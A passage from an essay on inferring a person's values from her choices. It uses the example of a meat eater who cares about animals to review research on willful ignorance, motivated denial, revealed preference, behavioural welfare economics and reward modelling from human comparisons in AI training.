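Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, ran the Oklahoma survey in which respondents chose between a blank screen and a picture of how farmers house pregnant pigs. About a third of the respondents admitted to being willfully ignorant about pork production. The screen choice alone is weak evidence against indifference, because people with no preference who picked at random would choose the blank screen half the time, and a squeamish person might choose it without caring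 about pigs. The wish to avoid guilt is better evidence, since someone who doesn't care has no guilt to avoid.

Charging a small fee for the blank screen would make the test more precise, because people with no preference wouldn't pay. Replacing the picture with a few written facts would reduce the effect of squeamishness.

Asking people how they feel is less useful, because indifference and successful avoidance can feel the same. Onwezen and van der Weele sorted consumers into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, and Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance* summarises the results. The indifferent group reported little inner conflict, didn't feel responsible and didn't try to learn about the issue. The strategically ignorant group also reported little conflict and few negative emotions, but accepted that meat eaters bear responsibility and were willing to ignore the effects.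 A third group struggled with the problem.

If Ana says that her lunch doesn't trouble her, she could belong to either of the first two groups. We would learn more by asking whether she thinks meat eaters are responsible for how the animals live. Her distress at the farm footage is also evidence against both kinds of calm, at least on the evening she sees it.

Epperson and Gerster (2026), in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, used a laboratory experiment and data from university canteens to connect the avoidance of information to actual meals. They found that willful ignorance about farming practices increased how much meat from intensive farming people ate. People who preferred to avoid free evidence responded especially strongly when they received it, but their response disappeared within two weeks.

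This is some of the best evidence against treating avoiders as indifferent, because information about suffering shouldn't change what someone eats if they give suffering no weight. The evidence also doesn't fit the simplest version of denial, in which a person replaces bad news at once and eats as before. Either these people's denial took time, or the effect wore off for another reason.

Ana could change in at least two ways. She might revise her belief until $q$ is back at 0.2, or go on believing the facts while the feeling fades and $d$ falls. She would eat the same lunches in both cases, but an experimenter could tell the cases apart by testing what she remembers after two weeks. If she still knows how the birds live, the fading is closer to weak will. If she has forgotten that but remembers equally detailed facts about, say, the canteen's potatoes, denial is more likely than ordinary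 forgetting.

The effects of information seem to vary in how long they last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante with 215 economics students, in which half the classes learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the informed students' purchases, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the academic year. The information wasn't about animals, so we can learn little from this about Ana's particular concern, but the result suggests that a test of information should run for months.

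### Whether beliefs follow appetite

If Ana is merely misinformed, her beliefs about chickens should be the same whether or not she is about to eat one. If she is in denial, they may change when she picks up her tray. Psychologists have tested this by changing what people eat, or expect to eat, without telling them anything new about the animals.

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian asked participants to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then to judge a cow. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. New evidence can't explain the difference, because participants learned nothing about cows by eating beef.

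The effect on beliefs about suffering was only indirect, however, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a drop in expressed concern, which would show up as a lower $w$, than for a change in $q$. The timing of a survey also matters, because if a system asks Ana how much she cares just after lunch, she may give a lower answer than she would have before.

Bastian and colleagues tested the beliefs more directly in three studies. In the first, participants attributed weaker mental capacities to animals that people consider suitable to eat. This result alone might only mean that people don't eat animals they already think of as intelligent. In the second, meat eaters played down the minds of food animals when the researchers reminded them of the link between meat and suffering. In the third, participants who expected to eat meat soon played down the animals' minds more than others did, and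 doing so reduced their bad feelings.

The third study is the most useful for separating the readings. Ignorance alone doesn't explain why people's view of an animal depends on what they are about to eat. Indifference doesn't explain the bad feelings, unless participants were squeamish or worried about how they looked.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated this work in *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food*, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. They found a weaker effect than the original study did, but still concluded that people's denial of mind to food animals is motivated.

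People might play down the minds of food animals out of general habit, as the tree kangaroo result suggests, rather than to defend their own meals. To tell these explanations apart, Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, planned to check whether the effect is stronger in people who eat meat, as it should be if they are defending what they eat. In two studies with 355 and 251 participants, Tan, Bastian and Smillie, in *Meating of the Minds*, found that people more committed to meat more strongly denied animals' minds. That fits a defense, though people who already think little of animals' minds may also find it easier to become committed to meat.

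Eating meat may affect what people want to know as well as what they believe. *Appetite for Ignorance* (2025) tested this in two studies. Eating beef made people avoid information about what cattle do to the environment, but the effect wasn't consistent across the harms of meat.

None of this shows how much denial changes what people eat, because a real shift on a questionnaire scale can have little effect on meals. Suppose Ana cares and feels that concern fully ($w = 5$, $d = 1$). If the prospect of chicken lowers her $q$ from 0.3 to 0.2, her chance of taking the chicken rises from 85 to 90 percent. She would have eaten it at most lunches anyway, so most of the gap between her concern and her meals would still need another explanation.

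### Reminders and advance choices

To test for weak will, researchers have to change how much concern a person feels without changing what she knows, for example with a reminder at the counter. In *Seeing Animals, Choosing Plants*, Murray, Meleady and Hodson put pictures of living animals next to the matching meat dishes on the menu of a British university cafeteria. Over 3,674 meal sales, the odds that a customer chose a vegetarian meal were 22 percent higher with the pictures than before.

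Everyone in the cafeteria presumably knew that chicken comes from chickens, so ignorance isn't an obvious explanation. If Ana is weak-willed, the same change in odds would mean the picture raises her $d$ from 0.2 to 0.24 and lowers her chance of choosing chicken from 90 to 88 percent. But the picture might instead put her off the taste, which would lower $t$. Because the study compared two periods, a change in the menu or the weather could also have contributed.

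Ordering ahead should have a much larger effect if a reminder recovers only a small part of her concern. In their second study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave students something like an advance choice by letting them pledge anonymously, at the end of the discussion, to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The teaching assistant left the room, and students who wanted to pledge drew a doodle on a form.

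Of the 751 students present, 39 percent pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. In the later questionnaire, about three quarters of those who said they had pledged also said they had kept the pledge. If they were telling the truth, a third of all respondents kept it, in a group that was probably less than 5 percent vegetarian.

Many students pledged in advance to go a day without meat but kept buying it over the following weeks, which looks like weak will. But a day without meat is a small sacrifice that someone could make out of curiosity. The students had also just spent fifty minutes discussing the case against meat, so the pledge doesn't separate the effect of choosing in advance from the effect of the argument.

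Students also seem to have influenced one another. The pledge form was anonymous, but people at neighboring desks could probably see each other's answers. The share who pledged ranged from 5 percent in one discussion group to 79 percent in another. In one room, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, and others seemed to follow.

The students' longer-term plans were even less reliable. Some agreed that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week, or not at all, for at least the next month. Meat still appeared in 32 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 47 percent for everyone else. Some may have meant it and lapsed, and others may have agreed because it sounded right.

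In a cleaner test, a canteen would take orders at nine in the morning on randomly chosen days and at noon on the others. The menu and prices would stay the same, nobody else would see the orders, and customers couldn't change them. If Ana switched to the plant meal only on the early days, neither new facts nor a persuasive teacher could explain the switch.

Ordering even further ahead would also test what kind of weak will she has. In the simple formula, she feels her full concern whether she orders three hours or a week before lunch, so she chooses chicken 14 percent of the time either way. Under the hyperbolic discounting model from the previous section, the taste and the later remorse each count for only about a hundredth of their full weight a week in advance, so her choice is almost random and she orders chicken about half the time.

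The harmless chicken is harder to supply. Meat from a better farm is only a partial substitute, because the animals still suffer somewhat and the meat may taste different. If such chicken halved the harm and tasted the same, the log-odds under the three caring readings would be 2.7, a probability of 94 percent, which is even harder to tell from 90 percent. Schwitzgebel and colleagues knew of no humanely raised meat advertised at the restaurants in their first study, so they couldn't say whether students would have chosen it.

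### What the results would leave open

Suppose Ana watches the film, believes it, and takes the chicken only 14 percent of the time from then on. Ignorance predicts this, but she may instead have been indifferent before, with $t = 2.2$ and $w = 0$, and the film gave her a new concern of $w = 4$. Either way, the log-odds are now $2.2 - 4 = -1.8$.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues face the same uncertainty about their students. They suggest that the class could have changed what students believed, turned an existing belief into a definite plan for lunch, or changed their immediate reaction to meat, making foods such as ham look less appealing. These roughly correspond to changes in $q$, $d$ and $t$ in Ana's formula. The weak link between the students' opinions and their purchases suggests that belief wasn't the only cause, but the receipts can't show how much each change contributed.

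Early orders have a similar rival explanation. Ana might not care about animals but might want to look virtuous to colleagues who might see the morning order list. If looking virtuous is worth 4 points to her, her log-odds at nine are again $2.2 - 4 = -1.8$. At noon, everyone is busy with their own tray, so she gains nothing from looking virtuous and takes the chicken.

More tests can make both stories less plausible. The experimenter could offer harmless chicken before showing the film. Ana takes it 90 percent of the time if she is indifferent at that point, and 96 percent if she already cares. The canteen could also hide the morning orders, or let Ana choose between an order she can change at noon and one she can't. Someone who only wants to look virtuous would prefer the order she can change, because she could quietly switch to chicken later, while a weak-willed person who knows her weakness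 would prefer the one she can't.

But these results have other possible explanations. If Ana takes harmless chicken 96 percent of the time, she may have started with the weighed trade-off, and the film may have raised her $w$ from 1 to 5. Her log-odds afterward are again $3.2 - 5 = -1.8$. If she still orders plants when nobody can see, she may want to look virtuous to herself. The experimenter can never rule out every such explanation, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to Ana's whole policy, which already includes how she would respond to every film, menu and order form.

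The tests therefore narrow the readings only within a family of models chosen in advance. The calculation that gave $w = 10$ works if the film changes only $q$ and ordering early brings $d$ to exactly 1. The skeptic who thinks Ana overreacts away from the counter would reject that value of $d$ but predict the same orders.

Whether the film corrects Ana's ignorance or changes her values also affects whether a system should show it to her. If she was ignorant, the chicken was the worse lunch for her all along, and the film lets her act on a concern she already had. If the film changed her values, the chicken suited her until she saw it, and the system has changed what she wants.

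## Treating choices as evidence of value and excluding some as mistakes

Testing Ana narrows the possible interpretations of her behavior only if we also assume which of her judgments to trust. One group of assumptions relies on her own choices. Economists have worked on these assumptions the longest, because they wanted to say what is good for people without claiming to know better than those people do.

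### Taking every choice at face value

Under the simplest rule, revealed preference, if Ana takes the chicken when she could have had the plant meal, the chicken is better for her. She does so at nine lunches in ten, so a system that follows this rule serves her chicken, whichever of the four readings is true.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two ways to understand the rule. Ana's choices might be evidence of her goals, or they might deserve respect simply because they are hers. Bernheim and Rangel take the second view, which avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because someone who equates Ana's good with what she chooses isn't looking for hidden values. Equating the two is still a normative assumption.

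The best defense of the rule is that it respects people. Thoma (2021) writes in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that most economists share the ideal of deferring to people's own views about what is good for them or what they want. Someone can hold this ideal out of respect for people's autonomy while admitting that they are sometimes wrong about their own good. Every time Ana takes the chicken, she gives up a plant meal that is right in front of her. A designer who overrules her at nine lunches in ten because of a remark to a friend needs a good reason.

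Revealed preferences also have a practical defense. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) explains that they are hard to displace because they are simple, robust, detailed and available everywhere. A few weeks of lunches at different prices would show how much more Ana would pay for chicken.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has applied the rule to meat. He distinguishes aligning AI systems to what people would conclude after long reflection, which might be that hurting animals is wrong, from aligning them to people's ordinary revealed preferences, such as what they spend their income on. He writes that eating meat is generally acceptable judging by what people buy, and he sees little pressure on people to reflect and change their values.

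One reply to Barnett was that he exaggerates the difference, since most people probably think eating meat is fine. People also act on their moral views outside the shops. After campaigns, many companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, even though people eat few such eggs. If Ana votes for a law against cages, her vote is as much a choice as her lunch. The two don't have to conflict, because a law would change the lives of millions of birds and one lunch changes very little. But a system that learned only from canteen purchases would miss her vote.

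### Why random error is not enough

The main failure of revealed preference is that it treats systematic errors as preferences. If Ana chooses chicken at nine lunches in ten because she is weak-willed, the rule counts her repeated mistake as a preference for chicken.

Noisy rationality allows only for random mistakes. In the softmax formula, Ana's log-odds of 2.2 for choosing chicken equal $\alpha$ times the difference in utility between the dishes, so the difference is 2.2 points if $\alpha$ is 1 and 22 points if $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the learner assumes a lower $\alpha$, meaning that her choices are less reliable, it infers a larger advantage for chicken. No positive $\alpha$ would lead it to infer that the plant meal is better for her.

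Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, for instance when a decision's framing sways them. They also note that noisy rationality obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that a new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. To test this on Ana, suppose the canteen adds a second chicken dish that she likes exactly as much as the first. If her choices fit the rule, the odds among the three dishes should be 9 to 9 to 1, and her share of plant meals should fall from 10 percent to about 5. But if she takes the plant meal on the days when she thinks of the birds, another chicken dish makes no difference and the share stays at 10 percent. That result would suggest that her plant lunches are not slips.

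Revealed preference can fail even if Ana never makes a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that unlimited data on a perfectly rational person's choices can't show which situations make her better off, because she may care about what else she could have chosen. Suppose the plant meal is worth 3 to Ana on a day without chicken. When chicken is also on the counter, having to smell it and refuse it lowers the plant meal's value to 0, while the chicken is worth 2.2. Leaving random error aside, she takes chicken whenever the canteen serves it, yet she is better off when it doesn't, because she then gets a meal worth 3 instead of 2.2.

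Ana may not reveal this even when she could go to a canteen with no chicken. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that some people feel humiliated when they remove an option just to keep themselves from choosing it. If Ana is like this, she will never pick the meatless canteen, although she would be happier if it were the only one. She will then behave exactly like someone who enjoys chicken and feels no temptation.

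Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that a meal is worth the same whatever else is on the menu. That assumption is reasonable for most purposes but doubtful for someone whose lunch involves temptation or guilt. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest combining choices with other evidence, such as measures of happiness. If Ana were reliably happier on days without chicken, the canteen manager would have a reason to stop serving it to her, and he wouldn't have to decide whether her earlier lunches were mistakes.

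### Training language models on comparisons

Developers of language models often make the same assumption about the people who rate their models' answers. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes how developers train models on human preferences, for example by having people rank or compare answers. In the simplest case, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

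To turn these picks into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. It gives each answer a reward $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The log-odds are therefore $r(A) - r(B)$, the same formula as for Ana's lunch, with two answers in place of two dishes. Training first finds the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then adjusts the language model to give answers with high rewards.

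Suppose Ana is a rater, and the prompt asks for a lunch suggestion. One answer recommends chicken and the other a plant meal. If she rates answers the way she picks lunches at noon, she picks the chicken answer 90 percent of the time, and it gets a reward 2.2 points higher. If she is weak-willed and does half her rating at nine in the morning, when she picks the chicken answer only 14 percent of the time, she picks it 52 percent of the time overall, and the difference in reward is less than 0.1. The rewards then imply that she is nearly indifferent between the two dishes, which isn't true of her at either hour.

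Pooling raters creates a similar problem. If nine raters always choose the chicken answer and a vegetarian always chooses the other, the difference is again 2.2, and the vegetarian's conviction looks like random error.

Another prompt might ask whether the suffering of farm animals matters. If Ana answers as she would answer her friend, she prefers "it matters" about 95 percent of the time, which gives that answer an advantage of 3 points. Bradley–Terry scores the answers to each prompt separately, so the formula doesn't connect this judgment to her lunch. A language model trained only on Ana's noon ratings could therefore reproduce her meat paradox, telling users that animal suffering matters and then recommending the chicken.

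Ana's ratings also differ from her lunch choices because she doesn't have to eat what she recommends. She might rate the plant answer higher and take the chicken an hour later. Li connects preference training with the long-studied gap between people's attitudes and behavior, and notes that developers may know nothing about the individuals behind their data. Without that information, they can't tell whether a choice reflects a conviction, a craving or a wish to look good.

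### Following only the choices that agree

One way to defer to people's choices while allowing for mistakes is to follow those choices only where they are consistent. Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the available options and by what they call ancillary conditions, features of the occasion that may affect the choice but have no bearing on how good the options are, such as the time of day or the order of dishes on a counter. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

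Ana sometimes takes the plant meal and sometimes the chicken, so the strict rule would never rank them. To apply it to her, we can count the dish she usually takes for lunch under given conditions as her choice under those conditions. If she is weak-willed, she chooses the plant meal at nine and the chicken at noon, so neither is unambiguously better. The rule still ranks both above the dry cracker, which she never takes when she can have either.

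Such a ranking can have gaps, but it can't be circular. If the chicken beat the plant meal, the plant meal beat the soup, and the soup beat the chicken, Ana couldn't choose any of the three when the canteen served them together. She has to choose something, so there is always at least one lunch that no other beats. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks more options than theirs must sometimes contradict a choice.

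Bernheim and Rangel count the hour at which Ana chooses as an ancillary condition and accept the ambiguity in her choices. Treating "chicken that Ana chose at nine" and "chicken that Ana chose at noon" as different meals would make her perfectly consistent, but her record could then no longer guide a system that picks lunch for her. The system can only offer chicken that the system chose, and she has never accepted or refused that.

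### Discarding uninformed choices

To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices in which the person misperceived her options, for example because she didn't notice one, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. In one of their examples, a man chooses $x$ when he hears the alternatives described, and $y$ when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark when he had to read, we should trust his choice of $x$. In Thoma's example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over the mince pies because she doesn't know that they contain no meat, so we should ignore her choice of a worse dessert.

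Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misperceives her options when she makes it and it conflicts with what she chooses when she perceives them correctly. The choice may still be sensible given what she believes her options are.

This works well if Ana is ignorant. The system discards the lunches she chose before learning the facts, finds that she mostly takes the plant meal afterward, and serves her that. It can do this without assuming beforehand that she is ignorant rather than indifferent. If she were indifferent, it would discard the same lunches and find that she still mostly takes chicken after learning the facts.

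The rule requires someone to decide that the birds' lives are part of what Ana is choosing. She makes no mistake about the taste or the price, and if "chicken curry" is the only relevant description of the dish, she perceives it correctly. If she cares about animals, that is a good reason to include the birds in the description, but whether she cares is part of what the system is meant to infer. It is safer to include any fact that might matter to her and see whether it changes her choice.

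The rule also needs some informed lunches to keep as evidence, and Ana may have none. For people who can't choose well for themselves, such as patients with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would use the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound. The system could likewise use the informed choices of colleagues who ate as Ana does until they learned about the farms. But a colleague with the same lunches might have a $w$ of 1 where hers is 5, so this substitute could bring back the original problem.

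Motivated ignorance is harder to classify as a mistake. When Ana chooses the blank screen over the film, she may understand that she is choosing to eat chicken without knowing about the birds. If so, her choice of lunch rests on a false belief, but her decision not to correct that belief doesn't. The principle "respect her choices" supports two different systems. One respects that decision, leaves her ignorant and serves chicken. The other discards her uninformed lunch choices and may serve her something else, though she skipped the film to avoid having a reason to choose it.

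### Measuring what a person believes

Showing Ana the facts might change her values as well as her beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, propose a method that can avoid this, because it measures a person's beliefs without correcting them. They start with choices where the person's preferences are obvious, such as bets for money. Someone who wants more money and bets on tails must think tails is likely enough to make the bet worthwhile. Those beliefs can then help explain her other choices.

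In their example, a woman sees a coin land heads three times and then bets as if tails were due. She also prefers a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Turning down the extra fruit would be odd if she thought the coin was fair. Once we know that she mistakenly expects tails, we can infer that she likes oranges more than apples, because she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges.

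Suppose an inspector is about to report on the farm that supplies Ana's canteen. If the farm fails, the harm is as great as it could be ($q = 1$), and if it passes, there is none ($q = 0$). Someone offers Ana a ticket that pays a dollar if the farm fails. If she will pay at most 20 cents for it, she thinks the chance of failure is 20 percent, and her expected $q$ is 0.2.

The system has already inferred from her choices of harmless chicken that $t = 3.2$ and $d \cdot w \cdot q = 1$ at an ordinary lunch. With $q = 0.2$, $d \cdot w$ must be 5, so $w$ is at least 5 if she never feels more than her full concern. The system can therefore conclude, without showing her a film, that the plant meal is better for her by at least 1.8 points if the farm is in fact certain to fail.

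If she pays nearly a dollar for the ticket, her $q$ is close to 1, so she isn't ignorant. But then $d \cdot w$ is about 1, which is consistent with both the weighed trade-off and weak will. Kőszegi and Rabin say their method is clearest and least controversial for errors about objective facts, and weak will needn't involve such an error.

Bets could also show whether Ana wrongly predicts her own choices. At nine, she could buy a ticket that pays a few cents if she takes the plant meal at noon. If she bets as though she almost certainly will, and then takes chicken nine times in ten, she has made a factual mistake about her future behavior. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a similar mistake in an experiment by Giordano and colleagues on people addicted to heroin. Participants said how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose offered less than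 those in withdrawal, although the future situation was the same for both groups.

Such errors show that a person predicts her own cravings badly, but not whether those cravings should count as evidence of what she values. Ana might learn to predict every chicken lunch and still wonder whether those lunches are lapses.

### Discarding impulsive choices

If discarding uninformed lunches resolves ignorance, it seems natural to resolve weak will by discarding the lunches that Ana chooses when she is hungry. Suppose the canteen has recorded her choices at nine and at noon, before and after she learned the facts. For each reading, the better lunch depends on which choices the system keeps:

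| Choices the system keeps | Indifference | Weighed trade-off | Weak will | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Chicken | Chicken | No ranking | No ranking |
| Informed choices | Chicken | Chicken | No ranking | Plant meal |
| Informed choices made at nine | Chicken | Chicken | Plant meal | Plant meal |
| Informed choices made at noon | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Plant meal |

If Ana is ignorant, the system reaches the same result whichever time of day it draws her orders from, once it has excluded her uninformed choices. If she is weak-willed, the result depends on the time. Using only her morning orders yields the plant meal because it assumes that the choices she makes when calm reflect her true values.

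Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices alone can't settle whether to trust a choice made in advance or one made on the spot. Some people would trust the advance choice because temptation can't distort it. Others would trust the choice made on the spot because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance.

Asking Ana which of her choices should count doesn't help either. If she has to decide at nine whether her morning order will bind her, she is as far from the meal as when she orders. If the system asks her again at noon, she may want to reverse that decision. Asking her which of the two decisions should count requires another choice, which she also has to make at a particular time, so the same problem repeats indefinitely.

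Another way to decide between her morning and noon choices is to follow what she usually does and ignore the exceptions. At present, this rule favors chicken. But if the canteen took orders in the morning on nine days out of ten, the weak-willed Ana would eat chicken at only 22 percent of her lunches, and the rule would favor plants. The values it inferred would therefore depend on when the canteen takes orders. Bernheim and Rangel add that a person may decide best under the rare conditions.

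A more promising approach is to look for a real failure of perception at noon. In an earlier paper on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user encounters cues associated with it. That is a reason to discard choices made near such cues and keep those made in advance. It depends on evidence about the brain rather than a general preference for choices made in a cool state, and nobody has shown that the smell of a canteen curry has a comparable effect.

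A simpler failure, inattention, could explain Ana's low $d$. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, even though they know which side the traffic comes from. Ana may likewise know about the birds but not think of them when she picks up her tray. If so, her noon lunches would be suspect for the same reason as her uninformed ones. A researcher could get some evidence by asking her, just after she takes the chicken, what she had been thinking about. If she says she thought of the birds and took the chicken anyway, inattention is not the explanation, and there is no misperception to correct.

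### The inner rational agent

The dispute so far has been over which of Ana's choices reveal her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that she must have one. They call the attempt to recover a true preference "preference purification", and argue that it pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but hunger, inattention and weakness distort how the person acts on them. They argue that economists who take this approach have explained the distortions but have given no psychological account of the agent inside.

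"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but knows everything, reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he can take whichever dessert is more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover.

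A perfectly informed and self-controlled Ana would also have to weigh the taste of chicken against the suffering of the birds, and she might weigh them differently at nine and at noon without being mistaken either time. We have treated $w$ as 5, while the skeptic who distrusts her morning judgment treats it as 1. Infante and colleagues raise a third possibility, that she has no single real $w$.

An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen also makes it harder to trust advance choices. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. This was true whatever time of day the snack would arrive. So a choice made a week ahead can still depend on how hungry the person is when she makes it, and what Ana orders at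 nine might depend more on her breakfast than on how far off lunch is. The experiment does little to show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Ana's lunches can't be ranked this way, but her belief about the farm is objectively false. If she takes the plant meal at every hour once she knows the truth, we can discard her uninformed lunches without assuming an inner agent. Their objection is much stronger against treating her noon lunches as lapses.

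Thoma agrees with part of the criticism. If a hidden preference is an actual state of mind, she argues, it is implausible that everyone whose choices are inconsistent has one. If it is only what the person would prefer under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what she wants now. A person might have no wish to read or learn if she already knew everything, but that is no reason to take away her books now. Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach withstands the criticism because it doesn't require a complete ranking. Where Ana's informed choices conflict, the approach leaves the conflict unresolved.

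That reply saves the approach by leaving the choice unresolved in the case where a meal planner most needs help. If Ana is weak-willed, the planner learns that neither lunch is unambiguously better, and it still has to serve one of them.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends a more ambitious version. He argues that purification makes sense without an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural, meaning roughly that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than as a way of reasoning inside her head. Ana's attitudes don't fit together if she judges that the plant meal is better and takes the chicken. But she could make them fit either by changing her lunch or by deciding that the birds matter less to her than she thought, and consistency alone doesn't determine which she should do.

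Sugden's own alternative, as Thoma describes it, is to rank menus instead of meals. On this view, people are better off when they gain options and lose none. The canteen should keep both dishes and perhaps let Ana order early if she likes, but nobody has to decide which lunch she really wants. This approach works better for a canteen than for a system that has to choose one meal for her. It also conflicts with Kőszegi and Rabin's example of temptation, in which Ana is better off on days when the chicken isn't available.

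Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for the economists' models. A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. She can adjust them to form a consistent set of preferences and use it to reach a decision, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The designers of a meal planner could likewise set Ana's $w$ at 5. They could then defend the plant meal as a workable decision, but they couldn't tell Ana that they had corrected her mistake.

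Ana is conscious, though, and might call her noon lunches mistakes herself. If she said that she had overlooked or misunderstood something, Bernheim and Rangel would accept this as grounds for discarding a lunch as evidence of her values. If she said only that she wished she had been stronger, she would be restating the conflict they had already seen between her morning and noon judgments.

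## Relying on reflection, outside judges or the decision process

If Ana knows the facts, orders the plant meal at nine and takes the chicken at noon, discarding mistaken choices doesn't help a system infer her values. The system could instead consider what she would want if she knew everything relevant, what she wants to want, how other people interpret her, or how her brain chooses lunch. Each approach needs its own normative assumption.

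### What she would want if she knew more

In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, who reasons without error, would want her to want in her actual situation. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize he is dehydrated and milk would upset his stomach further. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, so those are better for him.

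To apply this rule to Ana, we can imagine Ana-plus, who knows exactly how the chickens live and feels Ana's full concern for them. She judges the lunches by $t - w$, so for each of the four readings she recommends the same lunch as the earlier calculation with $d$ and $q$ set to 1. A system can use this rule without a record of informed choices, as long as it can predict what Ana-plus would want.

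Under Railton's rule, the plant meal is better for Ana if she would want it once she knew the facts, whether a film about farms reveals a concern for animals she already had or gives her a new one. But this means that the plant meal could be better even for someone who has never cared about animals, simply because seeing the film would make her care.

Ana-plus has to choose for Ana, not for herself. Suppose Ana has made the weighed trade-off ($t = 3.2$, $w = 1$), but learning everything about canteen kitchens has put Ana-plus off chicken, so her own $t$ is 0.5. Ana-plus would pick the plant meal for herself, but she would prefer, by 2.2 points, that Ana have the chicken, because Ana still enjoys it. This partly answers Thoma's worry that a person's idealized preferences may have little to do with what she wants now.

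In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a powerful AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes largely agree.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that full information would lead a person to a single set of preferences. To compare a life in which she eats chicken with one in which she doesn't, Ana-plus has to know what it is like to live each one, and living one may change how she experiences the other.

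Suppose Ana's $w$ starts at 5, and Ana-plus has two experiences that Ana lacks. A month of looking after rescued hens moves her $w$ halfway toward 7, and a month in a restaurant kitchen, where dead chickens are routine, moves it halfway toward 0. If she looks after the hens first, her $w$ rises to 6 and then falls to 3, so the chicken is better by 0.2 points. If she works in the kitchen first, it falls to 2.5 and then rises to 4.75, so the plant meal is better by about 1.6 points. More experience doesn't settle which lunch is better, because if she alternated between the two jobs for years, her $w$ would eventually swing between about 2.3 and 4.7, and the answer would depend on which job she had done last.

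The order of experiences can affect $w$ even for a perfect reasoner. Someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same beliefs whichever evidence she sees first, but $w$ represents how much she cares about hens, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much anyone should care about them. A defender could average the two results, which gives a $w$ of about 3.9 and favors the plant meal, but averaging is a further normative assumption. The defender could also make a recommendation only when every order of experiences supports the same lunch, but that would leave Ana without a recommendation here.

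Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that real people also judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They add that philosophers have proposed several ways to reach a considered view, such as adjusting one's principles and particular judgments until they fit together, but that all remain vague and disputed.

Sobel also considers letting the informed person forget each life before she tries the next, and restoring her memories at the end. He doubts that anyone could take in so many lives at once and still judge them well. Rosati adds that someone with all those experiences might be so unlike Ana that Ana would have no reason to defer to her. Ana might have a reason if she saw the changes as improvements, but then the recommendation would depend on which changes she approves of as well as on the facts.

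### What she wants to want

Another rule makes corrections depend on Ana's approval. In the version from *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a system starts with the preferences that a person's choices reveal and corrects them for bias, but it may call something a bias only if she would endorse that label. For example, she might not want prejudice or worry to affect her decisions, or she might want to be more consistent over time.

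This could settle the dispute between the weak-will reading and the skeptic's. If Ana wishes hunger didn't determine her lunches, the system corrects her noon choices and serves the plant meal. If she thinks films make her sentimental and wishes they didn't, it corrects the evening reaction instead and serves the chicken.

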